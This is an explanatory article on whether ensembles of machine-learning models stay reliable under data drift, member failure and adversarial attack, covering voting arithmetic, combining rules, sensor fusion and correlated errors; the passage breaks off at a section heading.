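# Ensembles Under Data Drift and Adversarial Attack: Does Redundancy Keep a Machine-Learning System Reliable?

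## What redundancy is meant to do in a machine-learning system

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that do the same task, together with a combining rule that turns their outputs into one. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three models classify a photograph of a road sign, and two output "stop" and one outputs "yield", the system's output is "stop". People mostly build ensembles to gain some accuracy. They also build them for redundancy, which in engineering means installing more of a part than the system needs, so that it keeps working when one fails.

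*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) makes a typical claim for redundancy. It proposes that a self-driving car read signs with several different models and combine their answers by a weighted vote, and it reports that this can improve reliability even under deliberate attack. Judging such a claim requires some arithmetic and some idea of how models fail in use.

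### Three members and a vote

The arithmetic comes from computer hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered computers for space and military use, where repairs during operation are impractical. Their design replaces each module with three copies and a small circuit that passes on whatever output at least two copies give. Let R be the probability that one copy works. The trio works if all three copies do, which has probability R³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding the two gives

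R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For three models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, R is 0.9 and the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Exactly two members are wrong on 2.7% of inputs (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), and all three are wrong on 0.1%. Voting helps more when the members are better. If each is wrong on 1% of inputs, the majority is wrong on only 0.03%, so cutting the members' error rate tenfold cuts the majority's nearly a hundredfold. Voting makes results worse when members are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended using redundancy to supplement reliable parts, not replace them.

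All of this assumes that the members fail independently, meaning that an error by one member on some input gives no information about whether the others err on it too. If all three members have a 10% error rate and are wrong on exactly the same inputs, the vote is also wrong on 10% of inputs, and two of the members add nothing. The vote is never wrong if their errors never coincide. It can also do worse than a single member. The three error rates add up to 30%, and a wrong majority needs only two errors, so the majority can be wrong on as much as 15% of inputs. The 2.8% figure is one point between 0 and 15%, and the members' individual accuracies are not enough to determine where in that range a system lies.

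It is often reasonable to assume that parts that wear out fail independently. Software, however, fails on particular inputs, and an identical copy fails on the same ones. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) applies this warning to AI models, along with an old remedy, N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, designers have used diverse software in Airbus flight controls, railway interlocking and reactor protection, though an experiment with 27 such programs firmly rejected the assumption that failures are independent. Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the average program failed on 387 of a million test inputs, and the average voting trio failed on 131. If failures had been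 independent, the expected number for a trio would have been less than one.

### How members come to differ

Identical copies are useless, so the members of an ensemble need to differ. Training a neural network starts from random weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training data. The easiest way to get a different network is to train again from different random weights. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) explains that this small change is enough because networks with different starting points settle on solutions that behave differently, whereas variants sampled from around a single trained network behave much alike even when their weights are some distance apart. Sharing part of the training also makes models more alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate that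 models which share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate training runs would produce.

Members can also learn from different data. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so it sees some examples more than once and misses others. For deep image classifiers, *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found smaller gains from bagging than from different starting weights alone, because each bagged member had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

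Redundancy helps more when the models are trained more differently. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a standard image classifier with models that differed from it more and more, first in starting weights, then in training settings, architecture (the network's internal layout), training objective and finally dataset. The more the two models' training differed, the less their errors coincided. The standard model was right on 76.5% of the images in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The model trained most differently from it was right on 75.5%, and the two together were right on 83.4%.

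Finally, members can take in different inputs, such as camera images for one model and radar data for another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a commercial phishing-page detector in which each model analyses a different aspect of the page's image. But different inputs often carry the same information, so the members' errors may not be independent. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight house-price models, each with a different variable missing, and the models' errors still showed moderate to strong correlation.

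### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Data drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the system is running. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts electricity demand from time, temperature and humidity, and fails as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

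Those two causes do different kinds of damage. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but leaves P(Y|X), the probability of each answer Y given the input X, the same. If a summer is hotter than any in the training records, the inputs are new, but the relation between weather and demand may be unchanged, and a model that had captured it well would still predict correctly. Concept shift changes P(Y|X) itself. If many households install solar panels, the same hour and temperature go with a different demand on the grid, so the inputs look familiar but the right answers have changed.

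Papers define "concept drift" differently, so anyone comparing them has to check the definitions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term only for a change in the right answers while the inputs stay the same. It also describes label shift, in which some answers become more common but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. *CaDrift* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change over time and calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual". It also classifies drift as abrupt, gradual (old and new data arrive side by side for a while), incremental, or recurrent, as with the seasons.

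Whether the correct answers have changed matters more for redundancy than how fast the drift happens. If only the inputs change, members that rely on different features may fail on different inputs, so some may still be right. But if the answers change, every member trained on the old data has learned the old relation, and the better the members learned it, the more firmly they agree on an answer that is now wrong. Combining their outputs can't correct this, so somebody has to supply newly labelled data.

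### When somebody attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them (a case NIST describes), though a human driver would still recognise the signs.

To measure a model's resistance to attack, researchers set a perturbation limit, which bounds how much the attacker may change an input. For an image, the limit might cap the change to each pixel at a small amount ε, or it might cap the number of altered pixels. The model withstands attack on that image if no change within the limit makes its answer wrong. A shared limit makes results comparable, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Among 4,600 pages that the phishing detector, an ensemble, had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial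 examples. The attackers had used only simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring.

An attacker's method depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A standard method, projected gradient descent, changes the image in the direction that increases the error, trims the result back to the perturbation limit, and repeats. An attacker without the weights can send the system trial inputs and observe the outputs; recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand inputs. The attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting image on the target. An attack transfers when an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. Transfer is the main worry for an ensemble because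 a single altered input that fools most of the members defeats the vote, however many members there are.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and feeds them to the model with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the most promising defences but notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST also describes many published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. It therefore asks for tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

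In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, so the model is damaged before anyone uses it. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears in an input. Ensemble members trained on the same poisoned data can all learn the same backdoor.

Drift changes the inputs without regard to whether the system fails on them, and the ensemble's failure rate is an average over those inputs. A shared failure (an input on which two or more members are wrong at once) therefore does little harm under drift if it turns up once in a million inputs, but an attacker looks for that input. The 2.8% calculation does not carry over to attacks, even if the members' ordinary errors are independent, because it gives a probability over inputs that arrive by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026)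 sets out a condition that does carry over. If a strict majority of the members keep the right answer under every permitted change to an input, the vote keeps it too. Calculating a rate from this condition requires assuming that whether one member withstands all permitted changes is independent of whether the others do. Under that assumption, if three members each withstand them on 90% of inputs, the earlier formula guarantees at least 97.2% for the vote, but the assumption fails when attacks transfer between members.

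### What has to be tested, and against what

Research in this field often reports clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that are neither shifted nor attacked, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated limit. A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and the limit, and neither measure can substitute for the other. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored more than 500 models on clean accuracy, resistance to shift, resistance to attack and two further properties, and found the five largely unrelated. Ensembling raised the overall score, but that score is an average of the five, so it can rise without any improvement in resistance to attack.

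The claim that redundancy makes a system reliable therefore comes apart into three claims, which a builder can test separately for each threat:

1. When one member fails, enough of the others are still right.
2. The combining rule lets those members prevail. They can be present and still lose, for instance when two right members face three wrong ones, or when an average gives too much weight to one member that is wrong and very confident.
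3. Clean accuracy does not suffer.

The traffic-sign system would need all three. Members that resist stickers in different ways do not help if the weighted vote favours the one that has been fooled. A car that reads altered signs well but ordinary signs worse than before may be worse overall, since nearly all signs are ordinary.

An ensemble's clean accuracy should be compared with that of its best single member, since the builder could have used that model alone. The average member is too easy a baseline. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that, on the usual measures of error for predicted probabilities, averaging the members' predictions is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the members do on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn that when members differ in ability, an ensemble can beat the average member without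 beating the best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them alone scored 90.5%.

An ensemble should also be compared with a single larger model that uses the same computing power, since three equal members take about three times as much as one. Abe and colleagues found that larger single networks matched the gains of ensembles of image classifiers, on both ordinary and shifted data. Newer results for language models are more mixed. At equal total size or equal training compute, most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested still did worse than the larger model. But the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and ensembles of some model families overtook the larger model on some specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined the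 case where training data are scarce but computing power is not, and found that an ensemble of three small models beat even the projected limit for a single model of unlimited size. The case for an ensemble is therefore stronger when data are the constraint than when computing power is. These comparisons provide little evidence about attacks, so a builder concerned about them needs to test the larger model against the same attacks as the ensemble.

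## Combining the outputs when one member fails

Redundancy has its best chance when one member fails and the rest stay healthy. A process crashes, mud covers a lens, or a bad update ruins one model out of three. The right answer is usually still among the outputs, and often in the majority. Whether it becomes the system's output depends on the combining rule. (Several members failing at once is a harder problem, which the next section takes up.)

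### The rules, and one example

When there are more than two possible answers, the most common one may fall short of a majority, so many systems use a plurality vote, which outputs it anyway. An ensemble with an even number of members also needs a rule for ties. *Transformer-Based Active Learning for Data-Efficient Vaccine Epitope Selection in PRRS* (2026), which uses ensembles to pick vaccine targets, counts a tie as a yes. A weighted vote counts some members' answers more than others'.

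Most classifiers also give a probability for every class, and other rules combine these probabilities. The mean of probabilities picks the class with the highest average probability across members. Wang (2026) calls this linear pooling in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*. The geometric mean, or logarithmic pooling, multiplies the n members' probabilities for each class, takes the nth root, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The median takes the middle value for each class. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Any rule can also allow abstention, which means returning no answer when the members disagree too much.

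Suppose a task has two classes. Two healthy members each give the true class a probability of 0.6, and a failed third member gives it 0.01.

| Rule | Result for the true class | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes to 1 | Right |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.403 | Wrong |
| Geometric mean | 0.22 | Wrong |
| Median, or trimmed mean without the highest and lowest | 0.6 | Right |
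| Answer only if unanimous | No agreement | None |

The healthy members are the same in every row. Under two of the rules, one bad member overrides both of them.

### When a vote stops helping

The vote comes out well in this example, but it has a breaking point. Take a two-class task in which two healthy members are each wrong on a share p of inputs, independently of each other, and the third is wrong on a share r. The vote is wrong if both healthy members are wrong, which has probability p². It is also wrong if exactly one of them is wrong and the third member is wrong too, which has probability 2p(1 − p)r. The vote's error rate is therefore

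p² + 2p(1 − p)r.

One healthy member alone has an error rate of p. The vote has the same error rate when the third member's error rate, r, is 1/2, whatever p is. With p at 10%, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of inputs when the third member is also healthy, on 10% when the third is wrong half the time, and on 19% when it is always wrong.

A member that is wrong half the time on a two-class task does no better than guessing. A trio with one such member is exactly as accurate as a single healthy model but takes three times the computation. The two healthy members outvote the failed one only when they agree. They disagree on 18% of inputs here, and on those the failed member's vote decides the output.

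The break-even point stays at 1/2 even if the healthy members' errors are correlated, as long as the third member's errors are independent of theirs. Past that point, diversity among the healthy members makes the vote less accurate. If the third member is always wrong, the vote is wrong whenever either healthy member is. That happens on 19% of inputs if the healthy members' errors are independent, but on 10% if they are wrong on exactly the same inputs.

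Adding members helps a good deal. With four healthy members at a 10% error rate and a fifth that is always wrong, the vote is wrong on 5.2% of inputs, about half the rate of one healthy member. If the fifth member guesses instead, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of inputs, the same as with three healthy members alone. In general, adding a guessing member to an even number of equally good, independent members has the same effect as removing one of them.

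More classes also help if wrong votes are spread across them. Suppose there are ten classes, each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes, and the third member of a trio is always wrong. When one of the two healthy members also errs, the two wrong answers match only one time in nine, and otherwise the vote is a three-way tie. If the system breaks ties at random, its error rate is 13.7% instead of 19%, and the break-even point rises from 50% to about 72%. In practice, wrong answers tend to cluster because some classes look alike. If a failed member and a healthy one both misread a 50 sign as a 60, the two-class figures are the better estimate.

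The 15% worst case worked out earlier applies to a trio. For an ensemble of any size, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the vote's error rate is never more than twice the members' average, because a wrong result needs at least half of the votes to be wrong. This limit is looser when a question has more than one acceptable answer, because the good votes can split. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that with up to ℓ correct answers, a share of 1/(ℓ + 1) bad votes can be enough to make the result wrong. With two correct answers that share is a third, so if two healthy language models give different but equally good answers, a single failed model can force a three-way tie.

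### Confidence and averages

A vote ignores how confident the members are, but a mean takes it into account, which is why the failed member determined the mean's result in the example. Each healthy member was only 0.1 above one half, while the failed member was 0.49 below. If one of n members gives the true class a probability of zero, the others must give it more than n/(2(n − 1)) on average to keep a two-class mean on the right side. That is 0.75 for three members, 0.625 for five and 0.55 for eleven, so one member has less influence on the mean as the ensemble grows. With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole product zero, so one member can rule out a class however large the ensemble is, unless the builder sets a minimum probability.

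Using the members' confidence can also improve the result. Suppose two members give the true class a probability of 0.45 and a third gives it 0.95. The vote and the median are both wrong, while the mean is 0.617 and right. The mean also works better when a failed member's output reflects its uncertainty. If the failed member gives both classes 0.5, it doesn't affect which class has the higher mean, so the healthy members determine the result. In a vote, the failed member would still have to choose a class, and its choice would determine the result if the healthy members were evenly split.

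Averaging is also better than majority voting when the output should be a proportion. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) considers models that predict how groups of people will vote. If every voter in a group has a 60% chance of voting Democratic, averaging correctly gives the group's Democratic share as 60%. A majority vote on each voter assigns all of them to the Democrats and gives 100%. The paper proves that an average's error on a group's share is never larger than the members' average error, but a majority vote has no such guarantee.

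The choice between a vote and a mean thus depends on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But builders measure calibration on a working model, and a member may lose it just as it starts to fail.

### Medians and what they cost

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the result in its official communications. Some teams occasionally submitted implausible forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or anomalies in the incoming data. In July 2020 the Hub switched from the mean of the forecasts to the median. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that the two scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly.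 It did so in February 2021, when a spike in Ohio's reported deaths left some forecasts for the state orders of magnitude apart.

One drawback of the median was that its forecasts of cases tended to be too low. A median gives a single outlying forecast almost no influence, even when that forecast is right. In July 2021, only one forecaster in the Hub predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. A few weeks later, the same forecaster was still predicting growth as the wave faded, and it had the worst score of all. No fixed rule could have followed that forecaster in July and ignored it in August. The Hub also tried weighting forecasters by recent performance, which helped for deaths but did worse for cases in the later test period. A later section covers learning weights over time.

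*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has five language models score how harmful a medical answer is, and takes the median. If one model gives 0.6 and the other four give 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0.1. With two unreliable models, the median stays within the range of the three reliable scores, which is of little use when that range is wide. The paper overstates this guarantee by claiming that the result still equals the median of the reliable scores. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and the other two models both give 1, the median of all five is 0.5, whereas the reliable median is 0.2.

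The same project also shows how easily a failed member can be counted as a vote. In the code used for its reported runs, a model whose output could not be read after several retries would have received a score of zero, which means "no harm". This never happened in those runs.

Medians and trimmed means are weakest when healthy members disagree widely. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined estimates from several auditors, each of whom used separate data to measure how differently a model treats two groups. The honest estimates varied so much that, on one dataset, the median wrongly passed the model as fair in 60% of audits with no dishonest auditors.

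Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *Robust Federated Inference*. They combined 17 image classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data, and tested them on a benchmark with 100 classes. When the members' training data differed most and no member was corrupted, the mean was right on 77.9% of images, the trimmed mean on 74.0% and the median on 65.0%. With more similar training data, the gap between mean and median shrank from 13 points to 4. They then let an attacker control the outputs of four members. Under one strong attack, the median scored 50.7% and the mean 44.5%. Under a simpler attack, the mean scored 75.6% and the median 55.1%, and under the strongest attack the median was no better than the mean. For an ensemble this diverse, the median therefore lost 13 points when no member was corrupted and gained 6 points under some attacks. The trimmed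 mean was a better compromise because it lost only 4 points without an attack and beat the mean by 5 to 7 points under the two strongest attacks.

Dhasade and colleagues also proved a condition under which trimming is safe. Let σ be the standard deviation of the healthy members' probabilities, taken for the class where they differ most. With n members, up to f of them corrupted, the trimmed mean gives the same answer as the uncorrupted average whenever that average separates its top two classes by at least

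2σ(√(6fn)/(n − 2f) + √(f/(n − f))).

This threshold is about 1.85σ with one bad member among 17, but 9.9σ with one among three. Healthy members can meet the higher threshold only if they agree almost perfectly. Meeting it is sufficient but not necessary, so the trimmed mean of three members will often tolerate a bad one below it. Still, the high threshold is a reason not to expect much from trimming in very small ensembles.

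### Weighted votes

A majority vote gives every member the same weight. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) proves that this is the best possible rule when members are equally reliable, their errors are symmetric, all answers are equally likely beforehand, and all mistakes are equally serious. When these conditions fail, the best rule may let one reliable member outweigh several weak ones. On a two-class task with independent errors and equally likely classes, the best weight for a member with accuracy a is log(a/(1 − a)).

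These weights can remove the redundancy without anyone noticing. Suppose three members have accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80%, which give them weights of 2.94, 1.39 and 1.39. The strongest member outweighs the other two combined, so it wins every disagreement and they never change the result. This is the right choice while all three members are healthy, since the weighted vote is right 95% of the time and the plain majority 94.4%. If the strongest member fails and starts guessing while its weight stays the same, the weighted vote's accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a plain majority would still be right 80% of the time.

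So gaining the extra 0.6 points meant losing all protection against the failure of the best member. A builder can check for this by adding up the weights. If any member has more than half of the total, the system will fail whenever that member does. The proposed traffic-sign system also uses a weighted vote, and a later section covers how it performed under attack.

### Declining to answer

A system that can abstain has another way to deal with a failed member. In the strictest version, it answers only when all members agree. The table compares this rule with a majority vote for the earlier trio, assuming that the two healthy members are each wrong on 10% of inputs and that errors are independent.

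| Third member's error rate | Majority vote: wrong | Unanimity: right | Unanimity: wrong | Unanimity: unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 100% | 19% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Requiring unanimity keeps wrong answers rare in every row, but a single failed member can leave almost every input unanswered. In the last row, the system answers only 1% of inputs, and all of those answers are wrong, because the healthy members can agree with the failed one only when they are wrong too.

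A looser threshold is more practical. Suppose a five-member system answers when at least four members agree. With all five healthy, it leaves 8% of inputs unanswered. If one member becomes always wrong, it leaves 34% unanswered and answers 0.4% incorrectly, compared with 5.2% for a majority vote. It withholds about six right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. The rise in unanswered inputs is also useful because an operator can see it without knowing any of the correct answers.

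Measured costs can be substantial even when no member has failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested ensembles of five language models, selected for diversity. A plurality vote got 78.1 questions in 100 right. Requiring a strict majority, and counting unanswered questions as not correct, gave 72.4. On nearly 6 questions in 100, then, the right answer had the most votes and the stricter rule withheld it. (The best single model got 84.7, so neither vote was worth having for accuracy alone.)

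Abstention also depends on members giving different wrong answers. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) models a system that answers only if some answer has at least k votes and no tie. If k stays at 1, the chance of no answer approaches zero as the ensemble grows, and accuracy then depends only on the question's "deceptiveness", its tendency to draw models to a wrong answer. When members make the same mistake, they agree, so a rule that abstains only on disagreement accepts their wrong answer.

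Yes-or-no detectors can also be combined by outputting "yes" only if all members do, or if any member does. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tried both rules on classifiers that pick out members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, with 93% of detections correct. Accepting a detection from either of two gave the highest recall, finding 85% of the speakers it was meant to find. A majority of three gave the best balance between precision and recall. If one member fails and always outputs "no", a system that requires agreement never outputs "yes". If the failed member always outputs "yes", a system that accepts any detection does too. A majority of three tolerates either fault as long as the two healthy members agree.

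### Several sensors in one network

All these rules require each member to produce its own answer, but self-driving cars often combine their sensors' data before that point. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on such systems, distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or nearly raw sensor data, from late fusion, which runs a separate model for each sensor and merges the results. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a third kind, feature-level fusion, which most current models use. Separate layers process each sensor's data, and a shared part of the network combines the resulting internal representations into one set of detections.

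Late fusion is an ensemble in the sense used here, but two sensors cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the camera model detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR model does not, the system can detect that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Feature-level fusion produces no separate answers to compare. The network learns during training how much to use each sensor, and if both sensors work throughout the training data, it has no examples from which to learn to manage without one.

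Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when a sensor drops out. They simulated camera loss by setting every pixel to zero. For LiDAR, they kept only the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, because none of the models could work without LiDAR. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which measures detection quality from 0 to 1.

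| Model | Both sensors | Most LiDAR data removed | Camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.685 | 0.079 | 0.625 |
| TransFusion | 0.645 | 0.034 | 0.576 |

Losing most of the LiDAR data cut the scores by 89% and 95%, while losing the camera cut them by 9% and 11%. The cameras still worked in the LiDAR test, but the fused model could not make use of them. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 0.356, more than four times the fused model's score with most of its LiDAR data missing. A late-fusion system with a separate camera model could have fallen back on that model.

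Adding a degraded sensor can be worse than leaving it out. BEVFusion trained on LiDAR alone reached a combined detection score of 0.693. Adding undamaged camera images raised the score to 0.714, but adding darkened ones lowered it to 0.679. For most other kinds of camera damage, such as motion blur, the fused model still did slightly better than LiDAR alone.

These are 2024 results, and newer designs do better. The simplest remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this 15% of the time, and its model kept 67% of its mAP with no LiDAR and 85% with no camera. Architecture also matters. *CrossRay3D* (2025) attributes TransFusion's failure without LiDAR to its two-stage design, in which LiDAR produces the initial detections and camera images then refine them. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to BEVFusion for cases where one sensor is missing or corrupted.

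Other designs estimate each sensor's reliability and adjust to it, which brings back something like a weighted vote inside the network. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses a camera, LiDAR or fused branch separately for each object, because rain may affect a whole scene while a parked van may hide only one pedestrian. The method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) gives less weight to camera features that it estimates to be unreliable. When sensors failed, its score dropped by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier fusion model. Unlike the fixed weights in the earlier example, these weights can change when a sensor fails, but they depend on an accurate reliability estimate.

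A deliberate attack on one sensor is a harder test than the loss of that sensor. Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR models through the camera alone. On two of the models, mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353. Across all the models, the average detection score of a targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. The camera was the less important sensor, and in the sensor-loss tests a black camera image had lowered the score by only about a tenth. The two studies used different models and scenes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that an altered image adds false information in a form the network has learned to use, while a black image adds no information.

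Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine cameras with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Strong blur on the front camera cut the mAP of the two object-detection models by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by about 3%. For the three models that estimate distances, even the mildest setting of one kind of motion blur raised the average error by between about 50% and 251%, while losing 70% of the radar points raised it by 2% to 4%. The researchers used generic distortions such as blur, not changes optimised against each model, so an attacker could probably do more damage.

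Bad radar data do little harm because radar has little influence on the detection models. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models typically propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match them. Good radar data therefore cannot compensate for a bad camera, and the radar figures are not evidence of successful redundancy. The camera is the dominant sensor here, whereas the LiDAR was dominant in the camera-LiDAR models. So a car with two sensors may still have a single point of failure, which a builder can identify by disabling each sensor in turn.

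Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other, and switching to a fallback when one degrades severely. Checking before combining has worked well in a narrower setting. Many cameras merge several exposures of a scene into one image, and a pulsing light can corrupt some of the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that rejects an exposure inconsistent with the others before the merge, much as a trimmed mean drops an outlier. In a controlled night-time test, the defence caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median error in image brightness fell from 60% to 13%. Some error remained because the rejected exposure had contained information that the others lacked.

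### Matching the rule to the failure

Since no rule wins everywhere, the choice has to start from how members are likely to fail.

| How the member fails | Suitable rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes or returns nothing readable | Leave it out and combine the rest | One member fewer, and possible ties |
| Becomes unsure and reports it | Mean of probabilities | Exposure to confident errors |
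| Is wrong with high confidence | Majority vote | Loss of useful confidence information |
| Returns wild numbers | Median or trimmed mean | Accuracy, if healthy members differ widely |
| Fails as one sensor of a fused network | Sensor removal in training, plus a separate model for each sensor | More training and computing |

A builder who does not know which failure to expect can reasonably start with a majority vote of five members. Each member gets one vote, however confident it is. By the arithmetic above, the five-member vote is still more accurate than a single healthy model when one member is always wrong, but a three-member vote is not.

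Using a trained network to combine the members' outputs needs more caution. Dhasade and colleagues found that such a network, without protection, scored 30.8% at worst with four of the 17 members corrupted, below the plain mean's 44.5% under the same attacks. Training the network on corrupted outputs and adding a trimmed mean raised its worst score to 56.7%, with almost the same clean accuracy as the plain mean. The protection lengthened training from under two minutes to about an hour and a half, which is still short for a system that people will rely on.

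Whether to add abstention depends on what happens to the unanswered inputs. A phishing filter can pass them to a person, who in the five-member example would have to check 8% of inputs on a normal day and 34% after one member fails. A car needs a safe default, such as slowing down, for when the ensemble abstains on a road sign. If one broken member triggers that default on a third of all signs, the car is safe but hardly usable.

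## Measuring how often members fail together

Combining rules work best when only one member has failed. If most members give the same wrong answer, the right answer loses the vote, and if all of them are wrong, there is usually no right answer to pick. The members' individual error rates do not determine how often they fail together, as the range of 0 to 15% for a trio showed, so somebody has to measure how much their errors overlap.

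### Correlation and effective votes

The measurement starts from a table with one row for each labelled test input and one column for each member, with a 1 where the member is wrong and a 0 where it is right. If two members have error rates p₁ and p₂, and both are wrong on a share q of the inputs, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (q − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ between two members' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Two members that are each wrong on 10% of inputs are both wrong on 1% of inputs when ρ is 0, and on 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

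Now take N members that all have error rate p, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The share of wrong votes varies from input to input. Its average is p, however correlated the members are, but its variance is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The N members contribute a variance of p(1 − p) each, the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute a covariance of ρp(1 − p) each, and taking an average divides the total by N². With independent members the variance shrinks as N grows, so the share of wrong votes stays close to p and rarely reaches one half. With perfectly correlated members it never shrinks. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is the effective number of votes:

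N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Nine members with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent votes. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Language models do not do much better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, with the majority opinion of 100 people taken as the right answer to each. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

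Rewording the prompt or making the models' outputs more random hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tested whether the models fail together because some items are hard for everyone. He shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which preserves that kind of difficulty and breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.060. But items that people find easy may still be hard for language models, so this test probably understates the role of difficulty.

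The effective number of votes describes a variance, so it is not a valid substitute for the number of members in the majority formula. It is most useful for deciding whether to add another member.

### A common cause

Suppose three members are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and half of those errors come from a single event that hits all three, such as a blurred image. The event occurs on 5% of inputs. On the other 95%, each member errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, which brings its total back to 10%. The majority is wrong whenever the event occurs, and also when at least two members happen to err together without it:

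0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³) = 0.058.

The vote is wrong on 5.8% of inputs, compared with 2.8% if the members failed independently and 10% for one member alone. Voting removes most of the errors that members make separately but none of the errors caused by the blur. With nine members the error rate falls to 5.0%, and adding more cannot lower it further. A builder who needs fewer errors has to deal with the blur itself, for instance by adding a member that doesn't use the camera.

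### The Knight and Leveson experiment

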